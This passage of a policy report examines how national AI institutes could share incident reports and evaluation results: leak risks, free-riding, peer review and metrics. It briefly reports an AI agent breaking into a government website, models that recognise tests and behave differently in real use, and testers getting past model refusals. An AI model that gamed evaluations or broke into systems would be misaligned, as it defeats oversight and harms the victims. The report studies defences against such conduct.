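Members could close that gap by first sharing secrets that would do little damage if leaked. One institute could send another an evaluation a week before publication, with the developer's permission, and ask it to limit the findings to a few named people. If nothing leaks, they could next share details of a repaired flaw, and later of one that still needs repair. After each exchange, the recipient should tell the sender who read the material and what they did with it. Learning that a warning protected a hospital, for example, would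 give the sender a better reason to share again than a general promise of cooperation would.

Network members need to practise responding quickly, too. A monthly message to every contact point, with a reply due within the hour, would soon show which countries leave their inbox unattended. The network could also rehearse its response to an invented incident once or twice a year, including the calls from the AI institute to the agencies that protect hospitals and power grids. Such a rehearsal in Canberra might have exposed the nine-day delay before it mattered.

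Secondments, in which an official works for a partner agency for a year or so, build a different kind of trust. The visitor learns which lawyer has to approve a disclosure and which colleague answers the phone at night, and can help people at home understand a refusal from the partner that looks odd to them. But the host has to decide how much a foreign official may see, and developers may object to that official working near their unreleased models. A visitor could start with testing methods and incident exercises, and handle confidential files only if the developer and the law allowed it.

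Experience in the older networks partly supports gradual steps like these. Securities regulators' confidence in one another seems to have grown as they used their memorandum, although IOSCO's entry test and penalties also contributed. But BCCI's supervisors kept meeting and still did not act on what they knew. Even if members of an AI network knew each other well, they would need to agree on who follows up a warning.

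### What trust cannot supply

The main objection to building trust between institutes is that the institutes do not control the information they would share. A British official may trust a Japanese colleague but have nothing to tell her about a model that AISI has never tested. Developers decide which institutes see an unreleased model, and the US government has shown that it can interrupt foreign access even when the developer is willing to grant it.

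This objection is strongest for capability information. No amount of joint testing would have given the AI Office access to Mythos in May, and the US government could cut off a trusted ally as easily as any other government. Friendly relations among officials may still help a little, for instance when an American tester asks a developer to include a British team. But a government that wants reliable access needs some power over the developer, such as the AI Office's enforcement powers or control of a market the developer cares about.

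The objection is weaker for incidents because the victim holds part of the evidence. By 15 September, Services Australia had confirmed the flaw in its site and had OpenAI's email explaining how the agent got in. Australia could have sent the other NAAIMES members a short warning that day, without naming the flaw, so they could check their own government sites. An official in Canberra could have done this without access to an unreleased model or permission from Washington, but would have needed to know whom to call and to expect the recipients to keep the warning quiet while repairs continued.

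## Leaks and the misuse of shared information

An agency that promises to keep a warning quiet can lose control of it in four ways:

- hackers steal the file from its computers;
- an insider with permission to read the file gives it to someone else;
- a court or a public-records law forces the agency to release it;
- the agency's own government uses it to help the country's AI industry or security services.

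A safeguard against one of these risks may be useless against another. Encryption helps against hackers but not against an official who has the password, and neither encryption nor loyal staff can prevent a judge from ordering disclosure. Exemptions from public records laws that were written for domestic reports may not cover information from a foreign regulator. Misuse by the recipient's government is the hardest to detect because nothing becomes public. If a ministry told a national AI company which of an American rival's capabilities to copy, the US government would probably never find out.

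### How the risk grows with membership

Suppose that each of a network's n members has the same probability, p, of leaking a secret in a given year, independently of the others. All n members keep the secret with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent, that chance is 9.6 per cent a year for 10 members, the present size of NAAIMES, and 26 per cent for 30. Over five years, the chance for 10 members rises to about 40 per cent.

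The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, and some members are much more likely to leak than others. If nine members each had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking and a tenth had a 10 per cent chance, the network's overall risk would be 14 per cent. Leaving out the tenth member would cut it to 4.4 per cent. Checking members' security before they join may therefore reduce the risk more than keeping the network small.

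Leaks are not independent either. If every member stored files on the same system, one flaw could expose them all. Because these failures would happen together, a year without any leak is more likely for a given p. But a shared system is also a more valuable target, which may raise p. Wide circulation can raise p too, because an official may be more willing to talk to a journalist when thirty agencies have the file and investigators would struggle to find the source.

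The formula also counts every leak equally, although leaked instructions for a break-in could lead to another break-in, while a leaked warning notice would mainly embarrass a developer. It is therefore a good reason to restrict the instructions to a few people, but not to withhold the notice.

### Three breaches and what followed

In 2014 an employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed confidential supervisory documents to a former colleague who had moved to Goldman Sachs. Both men pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. Goldman dismissed the former colleague and paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. AI institutes face a similar danger because they and AI developers recruit from the same small group of specialists, who may stay friends after one changes jobs.

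The second case concerns the Egmont Group, a network of financial intelligence units, the agencies that collect banks' reports of suspicious transactions. At a meeting in July 2017, the heads of the units suspended Nigeria's unit by consensus. The statement from that meeting, Egmont Group's *2017 Macao* (2017), cites "repeated failures" to address concerns about protecting confidential information, including information from international exchanges. The heads also doubted that the unit was independent of the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC), Nigeria's anti-corruption agency. BusinessDay reported that the group had accused the EFCC of leaking sensitive information to the media and using confidential intelligence for blackmail.

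TheCable's *Buhari’s anti-graft war suffers massive setback as Egmont Group suspends Nigeria* reported that the group would expel Nigeria unless it made its financial intelligence unit legally autonomous by January 2018. Expulsion would have ended Nigeria's access to intelligence from 153 other members and made it harder to recover stolen money abroad. Nigeria missed the deadline, but in July 2018 it enacted a law making the unit independent, and the group lifted the suspension that September.

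In July 2019 a hacker stole data on several million people from the tax agency of Bulgaria, a country of about seven million, and journalists received part of it. The files included material from Eurofisc, a network through which EU tax authorities warn each other about VAT fraud, so the breach also exposed other countries' information. Some foreign tax authorities appear to have held back the bank-account data they would normally have sent to Bulgaria until it improved its security.

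Only the New York case involved one of the three model systems, and in that case an American supervisor's documents went to an American bank. The other two cases, involving the Egmont Group and the tax authorities' exchanges, fall outside those systems. None of the three shows how often bank supervisors, securities regulators or competition authorities leak each other's secrets. The lack of well-known examples might mean that their officials are careful, or that they deal with leaks privately.

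Nigeria's case is the most relevant to AI because the deciding issue was who controlled the unit. Several AI institutes are part of ministries that promote industry, so a partner might reasonably ask who else in the ministry can read detailed evaluation results.

### Why capability information is different

Leaked evaluation results can help a developer's competitors even if they never see the model. Bank inspections do not carry this risk, although a leaked one can start a run on the bank. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked results could steer rivals or malicious actors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. For example, a company that learns a model has found a weakness in a particular cipher knows where to direct its own computing power. Summarising a report does not always make it safe to share, because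 the dangerous part may be only one sentence long.

Test methods can be hazardous too. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers have to get past its refusals and draw out its best answers. Thurnherr points out that someone else could use the same techniques to misuse that model or a later one. Leaked test questions can also make a test unreliable, because a future model may score well only because it was trained on them.

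Developers can often fix the flaw described in an incident report, and a leak of the report then does less harm. But if a leak reveals that a certain kind of training produces a certain ability, that knowledge stays useful to rivals until they reach the same level.

### Thurnherr's three tiers

Thurnherr proposes that the British and American institutes sort any information that would be useful to share with the international network into three tiers. The tier depends on whether the material might contain a company's proprietary information and whether a leak could advance research into more capable AI or increase risks to national security.

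| Tier | Answers to the two questions | Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | No to both | Share by default | Lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of AI incidents |
| "Gray Area" | At least one unclear, neither a yes | Decide case by case | Early safety research; detailed test methods; risk estimates and capability forecasts; evaluation results sent after a model's release |
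| "High Trust" | Yes to at least one | Keep from the network for now, but perhaps share with trusted allies | Cyber incidents at frontier developers; evaluation results sent before release; access to unreleased models; model weights and other company secrets |

Most of NAAIMES's published work is in the first tier. Thurnherr puts detailed reports of cyber incidents in the top tier because they could show a thief how to steal a model, but says the network might receive less detailed versions.

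She expected some of her assumptions to become outdated, and they have. When she wrote, the British and American institutes had much better access to information than other members. The EU's AI Office can now demand documents from developers, while the British institute had no early access to Mythos 5.1. Her concern that companies would withhold information from an institute that shared too much still applies to the British institute, but less so to the AI Office.

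The incidents have also changed. Her cyber incidents are attacks on AI developers, but in 2026 developers' own models broke into other organisations. A report on such a break-in would belong in the top tier if it exposed weaknesses at the developer, yet the foreign victim and its government need it most.

Her use of release as a dividing line also works badly now. The agent that broke into the Medicare site was one OpenAI was using internally. Under her scheme, test results for a model that a company never sells could stay in the top tier indefinitely, even while its agents were reaching computers abroad. A better dividing line would be whether people outside the company are already exposed.

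### Safeguards and their costs

Experts want both more secrecy and more sharing. More than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society helped rank priorities for AI security in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They ranked deterring foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as most important, followed by trusted systems for sharing incidents and threat intelligence among developers, industry and government. Some of the authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, but they do not list the sharing system among those that would help their own businesses.

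Tiers let a network serve both aims, but someone has to decide which members belong in each. Members in the outer tier may conclude they were put there for political reasons, and officials who fear blame for a leak will tend to restrict too much information to the top tier. A review date on every restriction would help by making the sender justify keeping it.

Bank supervisors already use a rule of originator consent, under which the recipient needs the sender's permission to pass information on. The rule keeps files away from industry ministries and intelligence services, but it can also delay help. If a Spanish institute learned at night from its US counterpart that an AI agent was attacking a hospital, it would have to reach someone in Washington for permission before it could warn the hospital. The sender can avoid most of this delay by listing approved recipients at the start and marking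 the sentences that anyone at risk may see.

Summaries are the easiest protection to use and the quickest to send, but recipients cannot check them or tell how far to trust them, and may have to guess which systems they concern. For example, a hospital's engineers cannot tell what to fix from a statement that a model "showed advanced cyber ability."

A sender can also let foreign officials read a file in a secure room or on a locked screen without giving them a copy. The recipient then has no document for hackers to steal or a court to order released, although its officials' notes may still be at risk. This works well for a long evaluation report that a few specialists need to study, but poorly for an incident, because defenders have to load the attacker's network addresses into their own systems. Reading rooms also favour countries that can afford to send specialists abroad.

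Marked copies differ slightly from one recipient to another, for instance in wording or spacing, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. They may deter an insider from leaking a copy, but they don't help when someone describes the contents in conversation. Two recipients who compare copies can find the differences, and an AI model can rewrite the text in seconds. If a hacker stole the copy, the mark identifies only the recipient it was stolen from.

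Suspension worked against Nigeria because the country needed the network more than the other way around. An AI network could hardly suspend the United States, since it would lose its main source of information. The threat of suspension also gives a member that discovers a theft a reason to hide it. The Egmont Group offers a sensible model because, according to its statement, it suspended Nigeria for persistently failing to deal with concerns. An AI network could likewise suspend only members that conceal a leak or refuse to fix its cause, and let those that report one promptly stay.

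### The cryptography findings of 2026

The hardest recent decision about how widely to share information concerned encryption. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that their talks with the government began in the summer and that Google was involved to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

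The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt such research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The request came some weeks before the news broke in early December, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied, but *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused.

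The NSA is considering further restrictions. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limit how commercial AI users can search for weaknesses in algorithms. Faisal reports that the NSA might also get the first look at significant findings. If clearances were required, a researcher in San Francisco might need American approval to discuss a discovery with a foreign institute.

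The case for secrecy is strong. VandeHei reports that officials fear China could steal the work and use it to break encryption, and that the companies are responsible for their own security. Most defenders also do not need the mathematics, because their remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say these standards do not share the same weaknesses.

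The companies agree with much of this. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. But they defend the research itself, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries (Anthropic's published text).

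Other governments learned of the problem at different times and in different ways. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre heard from its American partner through classified channels. On 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was looking into an online rumour that someone had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, according to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026). It is unclear whether Washington had told the Germans anything.

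On 2 December, the NSA and two other American agencies publicly warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Two days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on a possible future attack on some of the newer standards, and it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to that research. The British agency's chief technology officer had to explain the day after the warning that they were not. Experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

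Countries that learned late may have lost data and money as well as time. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they can, and that organisations which buy equipment without the new protection may face costly replacements (Matishak and Martin). A ministry that ordered such equipment in October could have specified the new protection if it had known. Claessens (2026) reports in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* that within two days of the American warning, German authorities were not ruling out shorter deadlines for the switch.

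The damage from the delay should not be exaggerated, however. Britain knew more than most countries and still kept its existing timetable, which calls for the most important systems to switch to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030. Its officials said there was no immediate threat and that this encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic (Martin).

The NSA protects American systems but also breaks other countries' codes, so an unrepaired weakness abroad may be useful to it. This is awkward for foreign agencies that depend on it for warnings. No evidence has emerged that the NSA delayed the warning to keep a weakness open, but a foreign government could not easily rule that out and would have more trust in a civilian agency that does no code-breaking.

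Keeping the mathematics secret was justified, but there was less reason to delay the general advice. Governments had been urging organisations for years to adopt post-quantum cryptography, so advising partners in a confidential note to treat their deadlines as firm would have given an attacker little help. Explaining in the same note that Anthropic's published research was a separate matter would have spared partners some confusion.

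The most sensitive findings will probably still travel through intelligence alliances, whatever a civilian network offers. But the network's members could extend their duty to send short notices about model break-ins to cover any threat to systems used worldwide. A member that had given an ally the details of such a threat would then have to notify the rest of the network. It would need to tell them only which precautions to bring forward and whom to call.

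## Free-riding and evidence that members keep their commitments

A network that can keep secrets still needs members who are willing to share information. A member that shares a report uses its lawyers' time, loses some of the developer's goodwill and risks a leak, while most of the benefit goes to other countries. Each member would therefore be best off free-riding, which means receiving the others' reports without sharing its own. The usual remedy is to exclude members that hold back, but this works only if they would lose something by being excluded and the others can tell whether they are sharing.

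### A model of free-riding

Suppose the members of a network hold R reports in all. Each report is worth b to every member, and a member that holds s of them pays c for each one it shares. Suppose also that the other members share everything and always exclude anyone who refuses. A member that shares receives the other R − s reports and pays the cost of sending its own. A member that refuses pays nothing and receives nothing. It will therefore share only when

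(R − s)b > sc.

Suppose there are ten reports (R = 10), a member gains 1 from each report it receives (b = 1), and it loses 4 for each report it shares (c = 4). If ten members hold one report each, every member loses 4 by sharing and gains 9 from the others' reports, so they all share. If one member holds eight of the ten reports, it would lose 32 and gain only 2, so it refuses. The threat of exclusion is therefore weak against a member that already has most of the information.

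One refusal can also lead to others. Suppose two members each hold one of the remaining two reports. Once the large holder has left, each of them would lose 4 by sharing its report and gain only 1 from receiving the other's, so they stop sharing too. The exchange collapses even though each report would benefit the other nine members by a total of 9, more than its sender's loss of 4.

Rearranging the condition shows that a member shares only if its fraction of all the reports, s/R, is below b/(b + c), which is one-fifth with these numbers. Reducing c, the sender's loss from each report, raises this limit. If a sender lost only 0.2 from a short notice, the member with eight reports would lose 1.6 by sharing and gain 2 from the reports it received, so it would take part. This is another reason to begin with brief warnings that contain no trade secrets.

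The same arithmetic suggests why a network can succeed where separate deals between pairs of agencies fail. Two agencies with one report each would refuse to swap them, because each would lose 4 by sharing its report and gain 1 from the other's, whereas ten such agencies would all share. In a 2018 post on the Oxford Law Blogs, the accounting scholar Roger Silvers drew a similar conclusion from securities enforcement, where he found that a multilateral arrangement had much clearer effects than the bilateral ones before it.

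This assumes that a member that refuses to share always loses its place. If the others catch and exclude it only with probability q, the condition becomes q(R − s)b > sc. A member with one report out of ten then shares only if q is above 4/9, or about 44 per cent. A home authority that files away a near miss without telling the other members is much less likely than that to be caught and excluded.

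### How this applies to AI

Among NAAIMES members, the United States is in roughly the position of the member with eight reports, because most leading developers are American. China, the other main home of frontier developers, is not a member. The incentive to share is weakest for capability information.

Incident information is less concentrated than evaluation results because victims hold some of it. If the United States held half of the useful incident reports, it would gain from sharing whenever the burden of sending a report was smaller than the benefit of receiving a typical one. A network might therefore get American incident notices in return for foreign ones, but it would need to offer something else to get detailed evaluation results.

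Other countries are also trying to produce more results of their own. The European Commission has committed to funding an EU capacity to evaluate models by 2027, and Canada plans to expand its institute, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Their testers could find things that American testers missed, if developers gave them access.

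### What countries without leading developers can offer

In the example, the member with eight reports would lose 30 by taking part, but its reports would be worth a total of 72 to the other nine members. The others could therefore compensate it and still gain. They are unlikely to pay in cash, but they have other things that a home government or its developers might want.

Incident reports from users can contain information that developers lack. A developer can see what its agent did, but often cannot see what happened afterwards in a hospital or a port. Users may also run a model with public weights on their own computers, where the developer keeps no logs. Singapore's proposed pilot would collect such reports, but most countries still have to build the means to do so. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that only about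 a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Fewer than 30 per cent had such arrangements for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, although more than half took part in international mechanisms. The conference, a Beijing-based body, graded the countries from public documents, so it may have missed some confidential arrangements.

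Members can also contribute by testing models in languages and settings that the leading developers know less well. Joint tests by NAAIMES members have already covered ten languages. With only the public version of a model, Kenya's institute could test whether the safeguards work in Swahili or in a mobile payment service. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* records that draft bills in Kenya and Nigeria would also have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Those auditors could eventually produce more results than a small institute could alone. A developer can use such findings to fix its model, so they benefit the company as well as its home government.

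Market access is a stronger inducement. Some IOSCO members have restricted access to parts of their capital markets for investors from countries outside its memorandum, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How IOSCO Can Capitalize on the Success of its MMoU*. A group of countries could similarly let their hospitals and ministries buy AI services only from developers whose home authority sends incident notices. In *Outsourcing and third-party relationships*, a letter to the Financial Stability Board, Silvers (2021) proposed a comparable rule for banks, requiring outside suppliers of important services to be based in approved jurisdictions and to keep their data there. He acknowledged that firms wanting to escape oversight could also use the list of approved jurisdictions to see which countries to avoid.

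Small countries would have to act together for this to work, and some of the harm would fall on them. For example, a hospital might have to give up the best available model because of a dispute between governments. The threat is more credible if it covers only new public contracts and leaves existing services running.

Developers would also value fewer duplicate tests. If ten governments accepted one set of results, a company would have a reason to want its home authority in the network. But a host authority can accept those results only if it can safely rely on tests that someone else ran.

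These inducements need to produce visible benefits. Gekker and colleagues argue that a body for sharing AI security information has to demonstrate its value to participants to keep them. For a home authority, a monthly summary of foreign incidents involving its own developers' models might justify the staff time.

### When a supplier would share for its own security

The free-riding model leaves out any benefit that a sender gets from its own warning. The United States benefits when foreign computer systems are secure, because American companies and military bases use foreign ports and telephone networks, and an AI agent that has taken over computers in Spain can use them to attack targets in Ohio. American developers will also sell less abroad if foreign governments conclude that nobody will tell them when something goes wrong.

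Suppose a member also gains d from each report it shares. The condition for sharing becomes (R − s)b + sd > sc. The member with eight reports now shares if d is more than 3.75, which is slightly less than c, which is 4. If d is larger than c, a member shares even if nobody sends anything back.

A global public good benefits many countries whether or not they help provide it. A large country may gain enough from such a good to supply it alone, and law enforcement provides some precedent for this. In *Transnational Enforcement Leadership and the World Police Paradox*, Verdier observes that the United States has historically taken a prominent lead against cross-border financial fraud, cybercrime and tax evasion. He treats such enforcement as often a global public good. He also notes that other states have recently expanded their own enforcement.

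This makes American warnings about attacks on shared networks fairly likely. It gives partners much less assurance about other information, because a supplier acting in its own interest will choose what to send. The United States may share a report that an agent is breaking into European hospitals, but it probably will not share an evaluation that shows how far an American model is ahead. A new administration may also judge American interests differently. Partners therefore still need to know what information they are not receiving.

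### Entry checks, peer reviews and counts

Network members have three established ways to check on one another. IOSCO's entry test shows that a regulator can answer requests, but it is weak evidence that the regulator will.

Peer review can continue after a member has joined. The Basel Committee began reviewing its members' banking rules in 2012, under a programme that now covers 28 jurisdictions with 90 per cent of the world's banking assets. The procedure in the Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) has several steps:

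1. The jurisdiction compares its own rules with the Basel standards.
2. Experts from other members, who must be independent of the jurisdiction, go through the rules line by line and look for departures.
3. They estimate how much each departure matters, normally using data from banks that hold at least 60 per cent of the relevant assets.
4. They discuss their findings with the jurisdiction and propose grades.
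5. A separate team reviews the draft, and the full Committee approves and publishes the report.

The process takes about a year, and the reviewers have been willing to embarrass powerful members. The Basel Committee graded the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", as GlobalCapital's *Regulator Says EU Messed Up Capital Rules* reported. That was the second-lowest grade. The Committee has since given the grade a milder-sounding name, "partially non-compliant", which it calls clearer in its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2022).

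These reviews examine written rules. According to the handbook, the programme is not meant to judge how effectively countries supervise their banks, so a country could earn a good grade for rules that its supervisors never enforce. The International Monetary Fund and World Bank assess supervisory practice in a separate programme. A jurisdiction can also amend its rules until a cut-off date shortly before the final grading. This encourages jurisdictions to fix their rules, which is one of the programme's aims, but the grade then reflects the rules only after the jurisdiction has prepared for inspection.

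The Basel Committee relies on members' own reports to track whether they adopt its standards on time. The final Basel III standards were due to take effect in January 2023, with some parts phased in. By the end of September 2026, 47 per cent of member jurisdictions had put all of them into effect, according to the Basel Committee (2026). The figures exclude Russia because the record of its progress dated from September 2021. Self-reporting gave the Committee no way to track a member that stopped reporting. The peer reviews of the new rules on risk-weighted assets are due to continue until 2030.

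An AI network would need to review what members do in practice, because the main danger is that they fail to send reports. Officials from two or three other members could read a random sample of a home authority's incident files and check whether each qualifying report had gone to partners. Basel reviewers already sign a confidentiality agreement with the jurisdiction they assess, and AI reviewers could do the same. The United States might still refuse to open its files to foreign officials. In that case, an American auditor, such as a department's inspector general, could take the sample and publish only the percentage of qualifying reports that had gone to partners.

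Counting activity takes less work than either screening or review. IOSCO's total of more than 6,000 exchanges a year suggests that its memorandum is useful, and not only to the United States. Silvers reports that the SEC made fewer than 600 of the 4,803 requests in 2017. But a total leaves out what members chose not to send. For AI, a rise in notices could also mean that incidents had become more common, that developers had become better at detecting them, or that one member had split a single incident into several reports.

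A low count can be equally misleading. Earlier research had found that foreign firms listed in the United States corrected their published accounts less often than American firms did, but *Regulatory Cooperation, Enforcement, and Accounting Restatements of US‐Listed Foreign Firms* (Chang and He, 2025) presents evidence that the foreign firms had been systematically underreporting misstatements. These firms became less likely to misstate their accounts after their home countries joined IOSCO's memorandum. Likewise, an AI authority may report no incidents because its developers are safe or because they don't disclose incidents to it.

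### Statistical evidence from securities regulation

Researchers have looked for the effects of IOSCO's memorandum in enforcement records and investment data. In a 2020 article, Silvers examined SEC action against foreign companies listed in the United States between 1995 and 2010. His data cover 1,652 companies from 59 countries and 14,592 firm-years (a firm-year is one company observed for one year).

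Before a company's home regulator applied to join the IOSCO memorandum, the SEC took enforcement action in 0.63 per cent of firm-years. Afterwards it did so in 1.92 per cent. Some of that increase could have other causes, since the SEC became more active in general after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Controlling for companies' size, share price movements, industry and past lawsuits, Silvers found that the odds of enforcement were 2.79 times as high after the application as before it. When he also allowed for fixed differences between countries and for changes that affected every country in the same year, the figure fell to 2.18. A related estimate puts the increase at 0.84 percentage points, which is large relative to the earlier rate but still leaves enforcement rare.

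The design relies on countries having joined at different times. If enforcement against French companies rises after France applies, while enforcement against companies from a country still outside the memorandum does not, a general change at the SEC cannot easily explain the difference. Silvers argues that the timing had little to do with the companies themselves. The attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted the push for the memorandum, and a country's admission often depended on obscure secrecy laws and the workload of the officials reviewing its application. The result held when he excluded Canada and the United Kingdom, which supplied many of the companies, and when he excluded countries that joined early.

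Silvers accepts that the study is not a randomised experiment. Many countries changed their laws to join, so the study cannot separate the memorandum's effect from that of the legal changes it prompted. This matters little to someone designing a network, because the entry test exists to bring about those changes. A bigger limitation is that the SEC has unusual resources and legal powers, so a small regulator might not be able to do as much with the same evidence. Silvers was also affiliated with the SEC when he published the article.

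The comparison with bilateral deals is less clear than his blog post suggests. In the main test, a first bilateral arrangement with the SEC had no measurable link with enforcement, but a second was associated with about three times the odds of enforcement. Two agencies that keep improving their own arrangement may therefore achieve much without a network.

Silvers also studied markets outside the United States, looking at the spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share. It is usually wider when traders fear that someone else knows more than they do. After the home and host regulators had both joined, spreads for shares of companies with a foreign listing fell by 18 to 35 per cent relative to purely domestic shares in the same markets. In later research, he found that investment between two countries rose by 11 per cent after both had joined, relative to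 similar pairs of countries. These results suggest that investors expected cooperation to protect them, but do not show how often regulators answered each other's requests.

Lang, Maffett and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment*, studied companies in countries that signed the memorandum. They compared companies that also had shares listed in the United States, which the SEC could use foreign evidence to police, with companies that did not. Foreign investment in the US-listed companies rose by $110 billion relative to the others. An earlier version of the study used data on 1,232 mutual funds from 65 countries, with $2.2 trillion of investments. According to Chicago Booth Review's *When Financial Regulators Cooperate, Foreign Investors Benefit* (2018), funds based outside the United States increased their investment in the US-listed companies by 7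 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for American funds.

Investors from third countries therefore benefited from cooperation between the SEC and a company's home regulator, although their own governments may have contributed nothing. This free-riding is harmless as long as the two regulators gain enough to continue cooperating. An AI incident notice could have similar effects, because a developer that repairs its model after a Spanish complaint protects users everywhere. The study is weaker evidence for AI because companies choose whether to list in the United States, so the two groups may differ in other ways that affected investment.

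A network may also change what its members do at home. *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence* (Bach and Newman, 2010) studies insider trading laws in 116 countries between 1977 and 2006. Countries with direct ties to powerful regulators were more likely to adopt such laws, and IOSCO members that had adopted them were more likely to enforce them. The network may not have caused all of the difference, because countries that already wanted to police their markets may have been keener to form ties and join. If the pattern carried over to AI, close work with the EU's AI Office might help a country pass a reporting law, and membership of a network might help its officials enforce it.

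All of these studies concern securities regulators, who cooperate mostly by request. They give good reason to think that a non-binding memorandum can make requests work, but no direct evidence that members will send warnings nobody has asked for.

### Relying on another authority's evidence

An authority may also want to rely on a foreign partner's work when deciding whether a developer has complied with the authority's own law. Regulators in other fields can do this. In his debate with Verdier on Opinio Juris, Zaring counted mutual recognition in drug regulation among the achievements of regulator networks.

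If the British institute found that a new model gives little useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the EU's AI Office could accept the measurement without accepting any British view that the model is safe enough. It would apply European law to the British result and remain responsible for the decision. This division of responsibility suits most cases because governments can agree more easily on what happened in a test than on how much risk to tolerate.

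The AI Office should accept the result only if it answers a question that arises under European law. It also needs to know that the testers were independent, skilled and had access to the version the developer intends to sell. If the developer later changes the model or its safeguards, the AI Office needs to be told and may need a new test. Someone other than the original tester should also be able to check the result, since many institutes depend on developers for access.

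Common test methods are still scarce. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reports that the tests behind safety cases are not standardised, which makes the evidence hard to verify or reproduce. The World Internet Conference recommends that testers report a model's dangerous abilities separately from the risk that remains with its safeguards on.

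Regulators may make different decisions even when test scores are identical. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that the governments it covers increasingly require tests but in most cases do not address "what passing one would mean". Tests of whether people can stop or override a system appear in only two of the twenty, in guidance from India and the Australian state of New South Wales. If a host authority has set no pass mark, a foreign result can inform its judgment but cannot show that the developer complied.

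Before relying on each other's results, two institutes could test the same version of a model with the same tools, time and number of attempts. They would need enough tasks to tell a real disagreement from chance. If each ran 200 different tasks of the same kind, and the model succeeded at 60 per cent in one institute and 52 per cent in the other, chance could still explain the gap. At around those success rates, the gap would need to be about ten percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. After a few such exercises, the receiving institute could repeat a small random sample of each new test and accept the rest.

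A further difficulty is that some AI models can recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well in tests but differently in ordinary use could satisfy two institutes, so their agreement would prove little. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) therefore proposes comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in conditions like those of real use. It argues that a regulator that sees only the test record may be watching "safety theatre". It also suggests a shared registry where institutes would record which safety claims they had audited and with what restrictions. A foreign authority could check the registry before asking a developer to repeat a test.

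Testing a model cannot show whether a developer has met some duties, such as reporting every serious incident or keeping its logs. For those duties, the host would have to rely on another authority's inspection of company records, which the AI Office could supply more easily than most institutes could.

### Measures for an AI network

Members could judge one another on four measures, which a small secretariat would collect. The targets are suggestions for a first year, and each measure has a weakness that a reluctant member could exploit.

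| Measure | Calculation | First target | How a member could look better than it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of warning | Time from the incident to a notice reaching partners' duty desks | Within 24 hours of the home authority receiving a serious report | Count only from the day it received the report, and ignore developers that detect incidents late |
| Share passed on | Qualifying reports sent to partners, divided by all qualifying reports held | 95 per cent | Decide that embarrassing reports do not qualify |
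| Replies to requests | Requests that receive a full answer or a reasoned refusal by the deadline, divided by all requests | 90 per cent within seven working days; urgent requests within a day | Send quick replies with nothing useful in them |
| Drills | Invented incidents that reach the right official in time, divided by all those used | 90 per cent | Prepare specially for a drill it knows is coming |

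The secretariat should record the dates of the incident, the developer's discovery, the report to the home authority, the notice to partners and its arrival at the office that has to act. In the Medicare case, recording only the total delay would have hidden the nine days lost inside the Australian government, which were the easiest part to fix. When an agency requests information, it should rate whether the answer was useful, so that a prompt but empty reply does not count as a success.

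The share of reports passed on is the most important figure and the hardest to calculate, because partners cannot count reports they have never seen. An auditor who samples the home authority's files, including those it classed as not qualifying, would give the best estimate. Partners can make a rougher estimate themselves. If they learn of 20 qualifying incidents from victims, journalists or researchers, and the home authority had already sent notices about 12 of them, that suggests a rate of 60 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 36 and 81 per cent, so the network should combine several years of data before criticising any member. This method will also make most members look better than they are, because near misses have no victims to report them.

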